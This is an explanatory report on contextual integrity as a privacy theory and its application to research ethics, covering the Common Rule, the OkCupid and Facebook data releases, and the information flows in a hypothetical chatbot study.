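# Contextual Integrity as a Framework for the Ethics of Research on People and AI Systems

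## What contextual integrity says

Contextual integrity is a theory of privacy. Helen Nissenbaum introduced it under that name in 2004 and gave the first comprehensive account of it in her book *Privacy in Context* (2010). Its central idea is that privacy is the appropriate flow of personal information. A flow is appropriate if it fits the norms of the social setting the information comes from. Medicine, education, friendship and the workplace each have such norms, many of them unwritten. A patient loses no privacy by describing her symptoms to a doctor, but she does lose some if the doctor sells the description to a drug company.

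Nissenbaum built the theory to judge new technologies, but people who plan or review research on human beings also use it, and it now applies to studies of people who use AI systems. This report uses several terms from that research. A chatbot is a program that replies in ordinary language to what a person types or says. The provider is the company that runs the chatbot and can store or use what people tell the chatbot. A conversation log is the stored record of what a person and a chatbot wrote to each other. Informed consent is a person's agreement to take part in a study after the researchers have explained what it involves. An ethics board, which Americans call an institutional review board or IRB, is the committee that reviews research on people.

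### Why people object to the use of open information

Contextual integrity grew out of a kind of complaint that older accounts of privacy handled badly. Nissenbaum (1998) wrote about "privacy in public", the idea that people keep some claim to privacy even in places where anyone may look at them. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) discussed public monitoring and listed shopper cards and closed-circuit television among the ordinary practices on which intuitions remained unsettled. Many people mind both practices, even though neither uncovers a secret. Shoppers agree to loyalty cards by applying for them, and street cameras record what any passer-by could see.

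Those who run such systems answer that the information was already public or that the customer agreed. Nissenbaum thought the discomfort should be explained before anyone dismissed it. In *Privacy in Context*, a short 2007 statement that shares its title with her later book, she considers the argument that electronic toll transponders pose no new threat because drivers are already visible on the road. A collector taking cash did not know who the drivers were. At most he might remember a type of car and a rough time of day, and that information went no further. A transponder sends the vehicle's identity to a central database that also holds past trips and credit card details, keeps them permanently, and makes them available to many people besides the collector. The driver is as visible as before, but the transponder changes what information moves, who receives it and the terms on which they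 hold it.

### Secrecy, access and control

A patient's doctor, employer or close friend might learn that she has HIV. Most people would judge these three cases differently, and a theory of privacy ought to explain why.

If privacy is secrecy, a patient has full privacy about her condition only while nobody else knows of it. She loses some when she tells her doctor and more when she tells a friend, and if the news reaches her employer, that is a further loss of the same kind. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) grants that this view is clear but objects that it turns privacy into something people must constantly give up. The patient cannot get treatment without giving some up. Nissenbaum thinks so many people also speak of balancing privacy against security, convenience or public health because they assume that privacy means stopping the flow of information,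 which each of those goods requires.

Shmatikov quotes two well-known alternatives in his lecture slides, *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*. The legal scholar Ruth Gavison defined privacy as "a limitation of others' access to an individual". Under this definition, privacy has degrees, so a patient loses less when one doctor knows her diagnosis than when a whole town does. But the doctor and the employer each add one person to the number who know, and the definition doesn't distinguish between them. A defender could reply that Gavison was describing when privacy is reduced and left open when the reduction is wrong. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, a paper on how computer scientists apply contextual integrity to language models, class her definition among the neutral or descriptive ones. The reply is fair, but the patient still can't use the definition to decide which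 losses she may complain about.

Charles Fried, a philosopher of law, held that privacy is "the control we have over information about ourselves". This definition fits the case of the three listeners much better. The patient chose to tell the doctor and the friend, but she loses control if the doctor calls her employer behind her back. Other cases are harder for the definition to explain. If her job contract gives the company access to her medical records, and she signs because she needs the work, she has formally exercised control but still has a grievance. If the law requires the doctor to report her infection to health officials, she has no control, yet many people who would be outraged by the call to the employer accept the report. The definition could exclude signatures given under pressure, but then somebody has to decide which pressures are acceptable, and the answer for a job applicant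 will differ from the answer for a witness in court.

Nissenbaum (2013) denies that respecting privacy means giving the subject control, stopping the flow of information, or allowing no flow in a private zone. In her theory, control is only one of many conditions on which information may move, so it is too narrow to define privacy. For the same reason, she distrusts the "notice and choice" model common on websites, under which a company respects privacy if it tells users about a practice and lets them accept or refuse. A company can follow this procedure correctly and still do something with the information that no patient, student or friend would expect.

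Contextual integrity readily distinguishes the patient's three cases. The doctor receives the diagnosis as a doctor, in confidence and for the sake of treatment, which is how medical information ordinarily moves. The friend receives it as a friend, also in confidence, and may not repeat it. The employer has no established place in the flow of diagnoses, so if the doctor tells the employer, the disclosure departs from the norm even if the employer is kind about it and nothing bad follows.

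### Contexts and their norms

Nissenbaum uses "context" to mean a sphere of social life with a recognisable structure, such as health care, education, politics, commerce or family life. Each context has its own roles (in health care, physician, nurse and patient), characteristic activities (examinations and blood tests), norms of behaviour, and ends, or purposes. In the 2007 statement she imagines a visitor from outer space who reports home on a hospital and describes only the roles and the typical behaviour. The audience would not understand why people there cut others open and ask strangers intimate questions, because the report leaves out that they are trying to relieve illness.

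Nissenbaum warns against equating contexts with places. The link between hospitals and health care, or between schools and education, is loose. *A Roadmap for Applying the Contextual Integrity Framework in Qualitative Privacy Research* (Kumar, Zimmer and Vitak, 2024) points out that a teaching hospital is also part of education, and that a school is a workplace for its teachers. People also disagree about the ends of a context. In health care, they dispute whether prevention matters more than cure and whether doctors should steer patients or defer to them. Nissenbaum accepts this disagreement, and regards the ends as both the most contested part of a context and the part that defines it.

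The theory depends on informational norms, which are the norms in a context that concern information. "Norm" is close to "rule", but Nissenbaum prefers it because norms need no author and no text. Some norms are laws, such as the requirement that citizens declare their earnings to the tax authority. Others are unwritten, such as the norms against asking a colleague's salary or repeating what a friend has said about her marriage. Norms differ between cultures and change over time. They also require information to flow as often as they restrict it. For example, clients expect a lawyer to state her qualifications, and voters, whose own ballots are secret, expect to learn how their representatives voted.

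Informational norms are usually connected to the purposes of their context. Nissenbaum's standard example is medical confidentiality. Patients who fear that others will learn their diagnosis may lie to their doctors, change practices, or avoid care. If they have an infectious disease, this puts other people at risk. A doctor treating a patient with HIV therefore has a reason to keep the diagnosis confidential beyond the patient's own interest. The same concern for public health can also support disclosure, since reporting a disease to health officials helps contain it.

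### The five parameters

Nissenbaum uses five parameters to specify what a norm permits or what a practice does. The subject is the person the information is about. The sender passes the information on, and the recipient gets it. The information type is the kind of fact, such as a diagnosis, a grade or a salary. The transmission principle is the condition under which the information moves.

People find the transmission principle the least familiar of the five, though everyone knows examples of it. One is consent, under which information moves only if the subject agrees. Another is confidentiality, which forbids the recipient to pass the information on. Information may also move because a court compels it, because somebody has paid for it, or because the recipient needs it or deserves to know. Nissenbaum suggests that people might deserve to know whether their lovers have HIV. Friends usually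 follow a principle of reciprocity, confiding in each other by turns, whereas a patient does not expect to hear about her doctor's illnesses. The street camera also removes reciprocity, because the people it records cannot see who is watching. Sometimes the consent that counts is that of a parent, guardian or professional. Nissenbaum cites an American health privacy rule under which a patient may see psychotherapy notes about herself only if her psychiatrist approves.

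Changing any one parameter can make an acceptable flow objectionable. The table starts from a routine referral and changes a single parameter each time.

| What changes | The flow | Does it fit the usual norms? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A doctor sends a patient's HIV diagnosis, in confidence, to a specialist who will treat her | Yes |
| Recipient | The doctor sends the diagnosis, in confidence, to her employer | No |
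| Information type | The doctor sends the specialist the patient's salary | No |
| Subject | The doctor sends the specialist the diagnosis of the patient's neighbour | No |
| Sender | The patient's friend sends the specialist the diagnosis | Doubtful, since the friend learned it in confidence |
| Transmission principle | The doctor sells the diagnosis to the specialist | No |

Changing one parameter at a time shows which one people object to. The textbook *Bit by Bit*, which introduces the theory to social researchers, observes that many people would not mind their doctor sharing health records with another doctor but would be unhappy if the doctor sold them to a marketing company. Both the recipient and the terms differ between these cases, so a reader cannot tell which difference explains the reaction. Public arguments also mix parameters. Nissenbaum notes that in the Cambridge Analytica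 scandal, in which Facebook data reached a political consultancy, people were angry about the missing consent and also about who had ended up with the data.

Nissenbaum therefore insists on values for all five parameters. "The clinic shared patient data" leaves out the recipient and the condition, so two readers may fill the gaps differently and disagree because they are imagining different cases. She allows a value to be left out when the setting makes it obvious, as when the subject of a medical record is the patient. People's roles matter as much as their names. If the HIV patient's doctor is also her friend, the doctor is not automatically entitled to write in her file something heard as a friend at dinner.

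### The four claims and their history

The 2019 article restates the theory as four claims, each building on the one before:

1. Privacy is the appropriate flow of personal information.
2. Flows are appropriate when they conform to the informational norms of their context.
3. Five parameters define those norms: subject, sender, recipient, information type and transmission principle.
4. The norms themselves are open to ethical judgment, in the light of the interests of those affected, wider ethical and political values, and the ends of the context.

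Nissenbaum says a reader may stop agreeing with the theory at any point, for instance by accepting the first claim but doubting that five is the right number of parameters. In practice, people also depart from the theory without noticing. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu reviewed nine works that use contextual integrity to evaluate language models and judged that eight departed from the first claim. Some measured leaks of "private" data, others the sharing of more data than a task required, and others breaches of a statute. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu object that such work brings back secrecy or legal compliance under the name of a theory designed to replace them, though they do not call it worthless.

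The idea behind the second claim is older than the theory. Nissenbaum says it was "in the air" and credits the philosophers James Rachels and Ferdinand Schoeman with recognising it in various ways. The confidentiality rules of law and medicine had long recognised it in practice. She drew her picture of society as a set of separate spheres from the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who argued in *Spheres of Justice* that different social goods call for different principles of distribution. In her 2004 article, she applied his vocabulary to information and concluded that public surveillance violates contextual integrity and so amounts to injustice, "and even tyranny".

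That article distinguished two kinds of informational norm. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, explains the distinction through friendship. Norms of appropriateness govern what one may reveal in a context, and they are loose between friends, who may share their politics, feelings and perhaps sexual history. Norms of distribution govern where the information may go next, and in friendship these norms are strict. By 2007 Nissenbaum had merged the two, because attempts to write the norms in formal logic had shown that the kind of information and the conditions on its movement are both parameters of a single norm.

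The 2010 book added a procedure for applying the theory and a statement of the right the theory protects. In extracts hosted online by Internet2, Nissenbaum calls this a right to live in a world where our expectations about the flow of personal information "are, for the most part, met". She links those expectations to habit and convention, and to a general confidence that the flows support the principles, including moral and political ones, that people organise social life around.

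By 2019 Nissenbaum thought that she had given too little emphasis to the ends of contexts and that readers had overlooked them. She had also begun to doubt whether five parameters are enough. Her collaborator Anupam Datta, a computer scientist, had urged her to add a sixth for how the recipient uses the information, since American privacy rules for health and finance often mention use. She was "increasingly persuaded", because one company can buy another and so acquire data that the other could not properly have sent it. For now, Kumar and colleagues attach purpose to the context, while others include it in the transmission principle. Anyone who studies information collected for one purpose and reused for another will have to choose how to treat purpose.

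The second half of the 2019 article addresses a harder problem, inference. Nissenbaum retells a story of Gavison's in which a priest remarks at a party that the first person who ever confessed to him confessed to a murder. Another guest then greets the priest and mentions that he was the first person to confess to him. Anyone who heard both remarks can infer that this guest is the murderer. Nissenbaum describes a data food chain in which higher-order facts are inferred from lower-order ones, and she thinks her theory can handle cases where the lower-order facts have a recognisable meaning. Mouse clicks, sensor readings and bare coordinates are at the bottom of the chain. They don't fit any information type that a context recognises, so no informational norm covers them, but an analyst with enough of them may be able to infer something that a norm would have protected.

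### The nine steps

The procedure in the 2010 book, which Nissenbaum calls a decision heuristic, takes an analyst from a new practice to a recommendation about it. In plain words the steps are these:

1. Describe the practice as a set of information flows.
2. Identify the context at a familiar level, such as health care, and any narrower context inside it, such as a teaching hospital.
3. Identify the subjects, senders and recipients.
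4. Identify the transmission principles.
5. Find the established norms that apply, and mark where the practice departs from them.
6. Make a first assessment. A departure counts as a prima facie violation, meaning that it tells against the practice until somebody justifies it.
7. Consider the moral and political stakes: harm, threats to freedom and autonomy, effects on power, fairness and democracy.
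8. Ask what the practice does to the ends of the context, and what the stakes from step 7 mean in the light of those ends.
9. Recommend for or against the practice.

The list has steps for identifying senders, recipients, subjects and transmission principles but never mentions the type of information. It is sensible to follow Kumar and colleagues, who ask for information types, activities and purposes in the second step.

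The early steps are descriptive and establish how information moves, how it used to move, and whether the two differ. The later steps evaluate whether the difference is justified. Writers disagree slightly about where the line falls. Kumar and colleagues count five descriptive steps and four evaluative ones, while Zimmer, writing alone for a project on the ethics of data research, groups the sixth step with the first five. His division suits the purpose better, because the sixth step only names a mismatch that the fifth has already found, without asking whether it is bad. If the analysis stopped there, it would condemn every new practice for being new. Nissenbaum includes the later steps to guard against that conservatism.

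Kumar and colleagues worked through all nine steps using interviews with 54 people about fitness trackers. Other researchers had interviewed 21 of them in 2013, and Kumar and colleagues interviewed the other 33 in 2017. In the descriptive part, they found a fairly stable norm that patients choose to tell their doctors about exercise and sleep when the doctor needs to know. A tracker that sends its readings straight to the medical file departs from this norm because the data are continuous and far more detailed, they pass through a company, and the patient no longer decides what to mention. One interviewee found "the automatic aspect" odd. Another's tracker had recorded dozens of flights of stairs during a hurricane because the air pressure changed. Kumar and colleagues concluded that automatic transmission could be a prima facie violation.

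To decide whether doctors should refuse the data, Kumar and colleagues had to look beyond that finding. A patient who cannot explain her own readings has less say in her treatment. Insurers who tie premiums to activity may reward people who are already well off and charge the rest more, which would put care further out of reach of those who can least afford it. But a tracker that spots an irregular heartbeat directly serves medicine's purpose, and the version they discuss preserves the old norm because it alerts the wearer and leaves her to call the doctor. Interviews helped with these questions but could not settle them. People can report what they expect, but the case for changing an expectation has to rest on an argument about the context's purpose. Kumar and colleagues found that most human–computer interaction studies that apply the framework to data include only the descriptive part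 and omit that argument.

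## How the theory entered research ethics

Research ethics boards developed around medicine. American rules on research with people came partly in response to the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service followed untreated syphilis in rural Black men in Alabama from 1932 to 1972 while claiming to provide free health care. The Belmont Report of 1979 set out three principles: respect for persons, beneficence (preventing harm and doing good) and justice. In 1991 federal agencies adopted a shared regulation, the Common Rule, whose revised version took effect in July 2018. Elizabeth Buchanan and Michael Zimmer trace this history in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internet Research Ethics*, which they revised in July 2025.

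Under the US Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), a board may approve a study only if the researchers minimize risks to subjects and those risks are reasonable given the benefits and the importance of the knowledge the study may produce. The researchers must select subjects fairly, and they must seek and document informed consent unless the rule allows otherwise. Where appropriate, they must also monitor the data for signs that subjects are in danger, protect subjects' privacy and keep the data confidential. Privacy is one of several requirements, and the rule doesn't define it, although it does define "private information".

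### Who counts as a human subject

A board takes up these questions only if the study has a human subject as the regulation defines the term. A study can meet that definition in two ways. In the first, the researcher obtains information through intervention or interaction with a living person and then uses or studies it. Intervention includes drawing blood and changing someone's surroundings for the research, and interaction includes any communication between researcher and subject. In the second, the researcher obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates "identifiable private information" about a living person, even without any contact.

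Private information includes information about behaviour in a setting where people can reasonably expect that nobody is observing or recording them. It also includes information that people have given for specific purposes and "can reasonably expect will not be made public", such as a medical record. Private information is identifiable if the researcher knows whose it is or could readily find out. So a researcher who recruits students to talk with a chatbot and studies what they say has human subjects, but one who downloads strangers' conversation logs has human subjects only if the logs are private and identifiable.

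Even research with human subjects may be exempt from most of the rule. Surveys, interviews and observation of public behaviour are exempt if the researcher records nothing that readily identifies people, or if disclosure would not expose them to legal liability or damage their finances, job prospects, education or reputation. If neither holds, a limited board review of privacy and confidentiality can still make the study exempt. A separate exemption covers secondary research, meaning research on information that already exists for some other purpose. It requires no consent if at least one of these conditions holds:

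- The information is publicly available.
- The researcher records it so that nobody can readily identify the subjects, does not contact them and will not re-identify them.
- The information is health information, and federal health privacy rules already govern the use.
- A federal agency, or someone acting for it, uses information that the government collected for other purposes, under certain privacy statutes.

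Read literally, the first condition lets researchers study stolen private records that have been posted online, names included, without asking anyone. If a thief posts a clinic's records, for example, they become publicly available. They are also private information, because the patients provided it for treatment and could reasonably expect it to stay out of public view. For research that is not exempt, a board can waive consent. Buchanan and Zimmer (2025), in *Notes to Internet Research Ethics*, list among the conditions that the study poses minimal risk, that it could not practicably be done without the waiver, and that the waiver will not harm subjects' rights or welfare.

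### How online data slipped past

The definition of private information partly resembles contextual integrity, since it mentions both the context of behaviour and the purposes for which people gave information. But researchers and boards have often applied it by asking only whether the information is visible. They compare an open web page to a public park, where a researcher may watch passers-by without asking. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Buchanan and Zimmer describe how this reasoning extends to records that no passer-by could see. Websites log nearly everything their visitors do, so a researcher can argue that no visitor may reasonably expect to go unrecorded, and that the logs are therefore not private information. If that argument is right, people lose protection as companies record more of what they do.

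Boards disagree about such research. Zimmer and a colleague, Chapman, studied boards at 77 US institutions in 2019 and found that only 25% felt prepared to evaluate projects using big data. They also asked about a hypothetical study in which researchers copy readers' comments and usernames from newspaper websites to predict elections. The researchers don't tell the commenters, and the copying breaks the newspaper's terms of service. Of those who answered, 18% expected their board to call the study exempt, 21% expected a quick review, 33% expected a review by the full board, and 28% thought it was not human subjects research.

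European law handles public data differently. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person, whether or not it is secret. An IP address, the number that identifies a device on a network, counts if someone can link it to a person. Political opinions, religious beliefs and some other categories get extra protection. Data with names replaced by codes is still covered if further information would reveal who the people are. A researcher in Europe who copies public profiles therefore has legal duties whether or not an ethics board would call the profiles private. Ethics review is separate from these duties and varies by country.

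### The Facebook and OkCupid releases

In 2008 a group of Harvard researchers released the first wave of "Tastes, Ties, and Time", a dataset covering four years of complete Facebook profiles for an entire cohort of about 1,700 students at one college. They had tried to conceal the students' identities, but outsiders soon identified the college, which made individual students easier to find. Critics also objected that the students had never consented. Zimmer's 2010 article on the case, "But the data is already public", takes its title from the argument he was answering. The dataset showed more than a classmate would see by looking at one profile at one moment, because anyone who obtained it could compare a whole year group over time.

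In the second, cruder case, Emil Kirkegaard, a graduate student at Aarhus University in Denmark, collected nearly 70,000 profiles from the dating site OkCupid between November 2014 and March 2015. He created a profile to get into the site, then used a scraper, a program that copies data from web pages. It took usernames, ages, genders, sexual orientations, locations and answers to the site's 2,600 most popular questions, including some about religion, politics, drug use, infidelity and whether the person liked to be tied up during sex. In 2016 Kirkegaard's team put the data on the Open Science Framework, a website where scientists share their work. They also posted the data and a draft paper to the review forum of a journal that Kirkegaard ran.

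When someone on Twitter asked Kirkegaard whether he had tried to anonymise the data, he answered, "No. Data is already public". The draft paper also defended the release on the grounds that the data was already public and that the release "merely presents it in a more useful form". Kirkegaard kept the usernames so that later researchers could fill in what the scraper had missed, such as height, profile text and photographs. According to Zimmer, Kirkegaard did not seek consent from OkCupid or its users, or approval from any ethics body.

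Zimmer (2016), in *Wired Editorial*, compared the release to the Facebook dataset and to an even earlier release by the internet company AOL. In 2006, AOL published over 20 million search queries from 658,000 users to help academic research, and readers re-identified some of the users from their searches. Markham, in *OKCupid data release fiasco*, answered Kirkegaard that data come from people and that displaying the data can cause harm. A few days after the release, the Open Science Framework took down the file, which included information about people's sex lives, because OkCupid had made a claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act.

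The Common Rule did not bind a Danish student working without American federal money, and it might not have stopped him even if it had. He did not ask the users anything, and anyone willing to open an account could read their profiles. A review board might well have called the profiles publicly available, and the exemption for publicly available data does not restrict what a researcher publishes afterwards.

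### Zimmer's analysis of the OkCupid release

In a 2018 article, Zimmer applied Nissenbaum's nine steps to the case. The early steps involve describing the new information flow alongside the old one, and he reports most of the facts needed to do this.

| Parameter | On the dating site | In the release |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A member | The same member |
| Sender | The member, through the site | Kirkegaard's team |
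| Recipient | Other members | Anyone who downloads the file |
| Information type | A profile and answers to personal questions | The same details for nearly 70,000 people, in one file |
| Transmission principle | Members volunteer the details to find a partner | Nobody asks the members, and they cannot take the details back |

People on dating sites tell strangers things they might not tell a colleague, because the strangers are possible partners who answer the same questions about themselves. Kirkegaard had a profile, so the site's software treated him as a member, but he was not there to find a partner. His defence concerns only the visibility of the information, which is one feature of the original flow. The release changed the sender, the recipients and the terms on which the information was shared. Zimmer concludes that, given the transmission principles and norms of the site, "we can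 easily determine" that Kirkegaard disrupted contextual integrity.

This is still only a prima facie violation, so the analysis must also consider the moral and political stakes. The usernames matter most here. Many people use one name on several sites, and a reader who recognised it could learn an acquaintance's sexual orientation, drug use or infidelity. The members had no say in the release and no chance to leave the dataset beforehand. The eighth step is to consider the purpose of the context. People who expect their answers to end up in a public file have reason to answer less frankly or to lie, and a dating site works worse for everyone if they do. Zimmer finds that the release brought no direct or indirect benefit to the users or the context, and only degraded the community's values and goals. At the last step, he concludes that the release's effects are not justifiable.

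A defender of Kirkegaard could object to how Zimmer counts benefits, since most research helps people other than those it studies, and a test that counted only gains to daters would rule out much useful social science. The objection has merit, and the seventh step does allow for the value of knowledge. But it does little to justify this release, because researchers can study how religion and drug use are related among daters without publishing usernames. Kirkegaard kept the usernames so that others could collect more data about the same people, which adds to the harm. The verdict would be less certain for a team that scraped the same profiles but removed the names and restricted access to the data, because far fewer people would receive the information.

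### What Twitter users thought about being studied

Zimmer's argument relies on a claim about what users expect. Buchanan and Zimmer write in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that it is unknown whether social media users foresaw researchers harvesting their posts, and they cite a 2018 survey by Fiesler and Proferes that asked Twitter users about this. Fiesler and Proferes recruited participants in July 2016 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay, and gave each $1.50. They had 368 responses after discarding careless ones, and analysed the 268 from people whose main account was public.

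Of these, 61.2% had not known that researchers sometimes use tweets. When asked about current rules, 42.7% believed that researchers were not allowed to use a tweet without the user's permission, and most of that group thought doing so would break researchers' ethical rules. A larger share, 64.9%, said researchers should not be able to use tweets without permission. But few were hostile to research itself. About half were comfortable with the general idea of researchers using tweets. When asked to imagine a university researcher requesting one of their tweets, 53.4% said they would agree, 13.8% said they would refuse, and the rest said it would depend.

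Fiesler and Proferes then asked how people would feel if a study used one of their tweets under various conditions. The table gives the share who would be somewhat or very uncomfortable.

| Condition | Uncomfortable |
|---|---|
| A computer program analyses the tweet and no researcher reads it | 16.9% |
| The study includes millions of other tweets | 21.3% |
| The paper quotes it anonymously | 25.8% |
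| Researchers read it | 37.3% |
| The study includes only a few dozen tweets | 46.8% |
| Researchers also analyse the user's public profile | 55.4% |
| The paper quotes it with the username | 55.9% |
| The user had deleted the tweet | 63.8% |
| Nobody tells the user at all | 66.8% |

Every row concerns a publicly posted tweet, but the share of respondents who were uncomfortable ranges from about a sixth to two thirds, so public posting alone doesn't explain their reactions. Discomfort varies with who reads the tweet, what other information goes with it and on what terms. These conditions correspond closely to Nissenbaum's parameters. Age, gender, education and time spent on Twitter made no statistically significant difference.

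The overall pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages. People who take paid surveys may like research more than most, and the questionnaire told respondents that researchers usually don't inform the people whose tweets they use, which may have made them think about being informed. Some of the respondents' comfort also rests on a mistake, since individuals can still be identified in large datasets. Fiesler and Proferes deny that majority opinion determines what is ethical. They recommend asking permission where reasonable, letting people opt out, and not quoting tweets word for word without a reason.

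### What the theory adds to a review

A review board that uses contextual integrity can object to a study of public data while accepting that the data are public. It can also be more lenient than a rule that researchers must always ask permission. Zimmer gives the example of a ban on quoting tweets, which would protect some people but patronise others who had written carefully for the public and might want credit. In Fiesler and Proferes's survey, 18.3% of respondents wanted their username to appear beside a quotation.

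The theory also gives a board grounds to doubt consent that is only formal. In 2014 the public learned that academic researchers working with Facebook had altered the emotional content of nearly 700,000 users' news feeds to see how their moods would change. Defenders first pointed to Facebook's terms of service, which were over 9,000 words long, but the data policy in force during the experiment had not mentioned research. Even if it had, few users would have expected to become experimental subjects by joining a social network.

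Hutton and Henderson (2020), in *I Didn't Sign Up for This!*, applied the theory to the consent procedure. Asking participants about every item of their social network data wears them out, so Hutton and Henderson studied whether norms about what people willingly share could replace some of the questions. This might save participants a good deal of effort, but the risk falls on people whose wishes differ from the norm, who most need to be asked.

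Professional guidelines have followed a similar course. The Association of Internet Researchers (AoIR) issued its first ethics guidelines in 2002 and the newest version, *Internet Research: Ethical Guidelines 3.0*, in 2019. *IRE 3.0 guidelines now available*, by franzke, Ess and colleagues, describes the newest version as a supplement to those of 2002 and 2012 that covers big data and AI. It also covers the protection of researchers, on which AoIR (2025) has since published a separate guide. Researchers still use the guidelines for material that is public by design. A paper on Wikipedia in *AOIR ETHICS IN ACTION* (Zimmer, Vitak and colleagues, 2026) raises concerns about re-identification and community expectations, even though anyone can read the editors' contributions.

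Guidelines and theories do not change legal duties. A researcher who needs a board's approval under the Common Rule still needs it after showing that every information flow fits the norms, and duties under the GDPR also still apply. *Elements of a New Ethical Framework for Big Data Research* (Vayena, Gasser and colleagues, 2016) argues that existing regulation is ill-suited to big data and that oversight should cover all human subjects research, which is a case for changing the law. The theory's later steps also do not match a US board's powers. Nissenbaum tells analysts to consider effects on power and democracy, but HHS tells boards not to count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings, such as effects on public policy, among the study's risks.

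The theory also cannot replace the weighing of physical and psychological risk. A drug trial may keep every record confidential and still injure people. Even if Facebook had handled its users' data exactly as they expected, it would still have tried to change the moods of people who did not know they were in an experiment. A board reviewing a study in which distressed people talk with a chatbot has to assess how likely the conversations are to worsen their distress, and what the researchers will do if that happens.

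## Listing the information flows in a chatbot study

The first of Nissenbaum's nine steps is to describe a practice as a set of information flows. This takes more work for a chatbot study than for a paper questionnaire, which goes from the participant to the researcher. A conversation with a chatbot reaches the provider first, and other companies may get parts of it.

In a hypothetical study, a university team recruits sixty adults to talk with a commercial chatbot about stress at work for four weeks. Each participant opens an account with the chatbot's provider and agrees to let the provider send their conversation logs to the team every Friday. The university stores the logs. A second AI model, run by a different company, codes them by labeling each conversation by topic and estimating how stressed the participant is. At the end, the team removes names and employers from the data set and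 publishes it.

The team might tell participants that it will "collect and analyse your conversations". That phrase covers at least six flows.

| Flow | Subject | Sender | Recipient | Information type | Transmission principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Participant | Participant | Provider, through its chatbot | Messages about stress at work, account details | The provider's terms and the account's privacy settings |
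| Transfer | Participant | Provider | University team | Full conversation logs | Participant's consent, for this study only, in confidence |
| Coding | Participant | University team | Company that runs the second model | Logs without account details | A contract that forbids other uses and requires deletion |
| Remarks about others | Managers, colleagues, relatives | Participant, through the provider | University team | Conduct, health, pay, family troubles | Participant's consent only |
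| Inferences | Participant | Company that runs the second model | University team | Stress estimates, guesses about mood or drinking | Consent to "analysis", with no list of what the model may infer |
| Release | Participants and people they mentioned | University team | Anyone | Cleaned conversations and codes | Consent to data sharing, with no way to recall copies |

The table names the provider as the recipient of the conversation, which leaves open whether the chatbot itself could be one.

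The file transferred to the research team contains information about the participant and her remarks about other people. If a participant writes that her manager drinks at lunch, the team learns something about her stress and his drinking. The manager is a mentioned person, someone the conversation is about who takes no part in it, and he has not agreed to anything. To identify both flows, the team must ask who each piece of information is about, because a list of files would show only one. The later, evaluative steps address whether the team may keep the remark.

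The inferences need their own row because the participant never sent them. She described her week, and the model produced a stress score that she has not seen and can't correct. The kind of inference may matter too. At a 2026 symposium on contextual integrity, Shore Ingber and Andalibi presented a survey in which 598 people judged short scenarios about AI-generated information. Respondents found it more appropriate to pass on outputs about a person's present or near future than outputs about the distant future (Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider, 2026, *The 8th PrivaCI Symposium Report*). If the second model estimates both how stressed a participant is now and how likely she is to leave her profession within ten years, the team should list them as two information types.

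The transmission principle for the conversation itself is the hardest cell to fill in. "The provider's terms" is only a placeholder until somebody reads them. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, compared the policies and settings of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek as they stood in February 2026. All five services trained on consumer conversations by default, and all reserved the right to have people read them. At one provider, agreeing to training also extended storage from 30 days to five years. At two or more of the others, a single click on the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button overrode the user's refusal of training for the whole conversation. In the stress study, a team that had switched off training on every account could easily permit it again by asking participants to rate the chatbot's answers with these buttons.

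### Writing a flow as a rule

*Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Barth, Datta and colleagues, 2006), which Nissenbaum wrote with three computer scientists, puts part of the theory in mathematical form. It divides norms into positive ones, which permit a transmission, and negative ones, which forbid it. It uses temporal logic, a branch of logic for statements about the order of events, so that a norm can refer to earlier events such as consent and to later duties such as notification.

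DeYoung, Garg and colleagues (2010), in *Experiences in the Logical Specification of the HIPAA and GLBA Privacy Laws*, state the rule for combining the norms. A transmission is allowed if it meets at least one permitting norm and breaks no forbidding norm:

```
allowed = (P1 or P2 or ... or Pn) and (N1 and N2 and ... and Nm)
```

Each P is the condition in a permitting norm. Each N is the condition that a forbidding norm requires, so N is true when the transmission respects that norm. A transmission that breaks one prohibition is not allowed, however many norms permit it. DeYoung and colleagues tested this structure by writing out the parts of two American laws, on health and financial privacy, that govern transmissions. The result ran to about 120 pages, including the legal text and explanations. They found that giving prohibitions priority matched the intent of the laws.

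The slightly later notation in *Understanding and Protecting Privacy*, by Datta, Blocki and colleagues, can express the weekly transfer in the stress study. Here m is the file, q is any person it contains information about, t is the type of that information, and T is the time of the transfer. This example adds the term "withdraws" to the notation.

```
For all m, q, t and T:
if    send(provider, team, m, T) and tagged(m, q, t)
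then  inrole(team, researcher, T)
      and purp(m, stress-study)
      and there is a time T1 < T with
          consents(q, sendaction(provider, team, (q, t)), T1)
      and there is no time T2 <= T with withdraws(q, T2)
```

In words, the provider may send the team information about a person only if the team is acting as researchers, the purpose is the stress study, the person consented to this transmission beforehand, and the person has not withdrawn. The first three conditions make up one permitting norm, and the last is a forbidding norm. Of Nissenbaum's five parameters, sender, recipient, subject and information type appear as terms, and the conditions on purpose, consent and withdrawal together make up the fifth, the transmission principle.

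Suppose a participant consents on 1 March and the provider sends her first log on 6 March. This transfer meets every condition. She withdraws on 10 March, but an automatic process sends the second log on 13 March. The second transfer satisfies the permitting norm, because she had consented earlier, but it violates the forbidding norm, so it is not allowed under the rule. If the provider had sent a log in February, her consent on 1 March would not have made that transfer permissible, because consent has to come first.

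The rule must also hold for the manager, since it covers every person in the file, and he has consented to nothing. As written, it therefore blocks any log that mentions him, unless the team can state and defend a second permitting norm for remarks about other people. The team can easily miss this gap when only the participant signs a consent form.

The notation works less well for conversations than for hospital records because Datta and colleagues assume that the sender tags each message with the kinds of information it contains. The fields in a medical record make this possible, but nobody tags the messages in a chat log. In the stress study, the first attempt to tag them is the coding, which happens after the university has the file.

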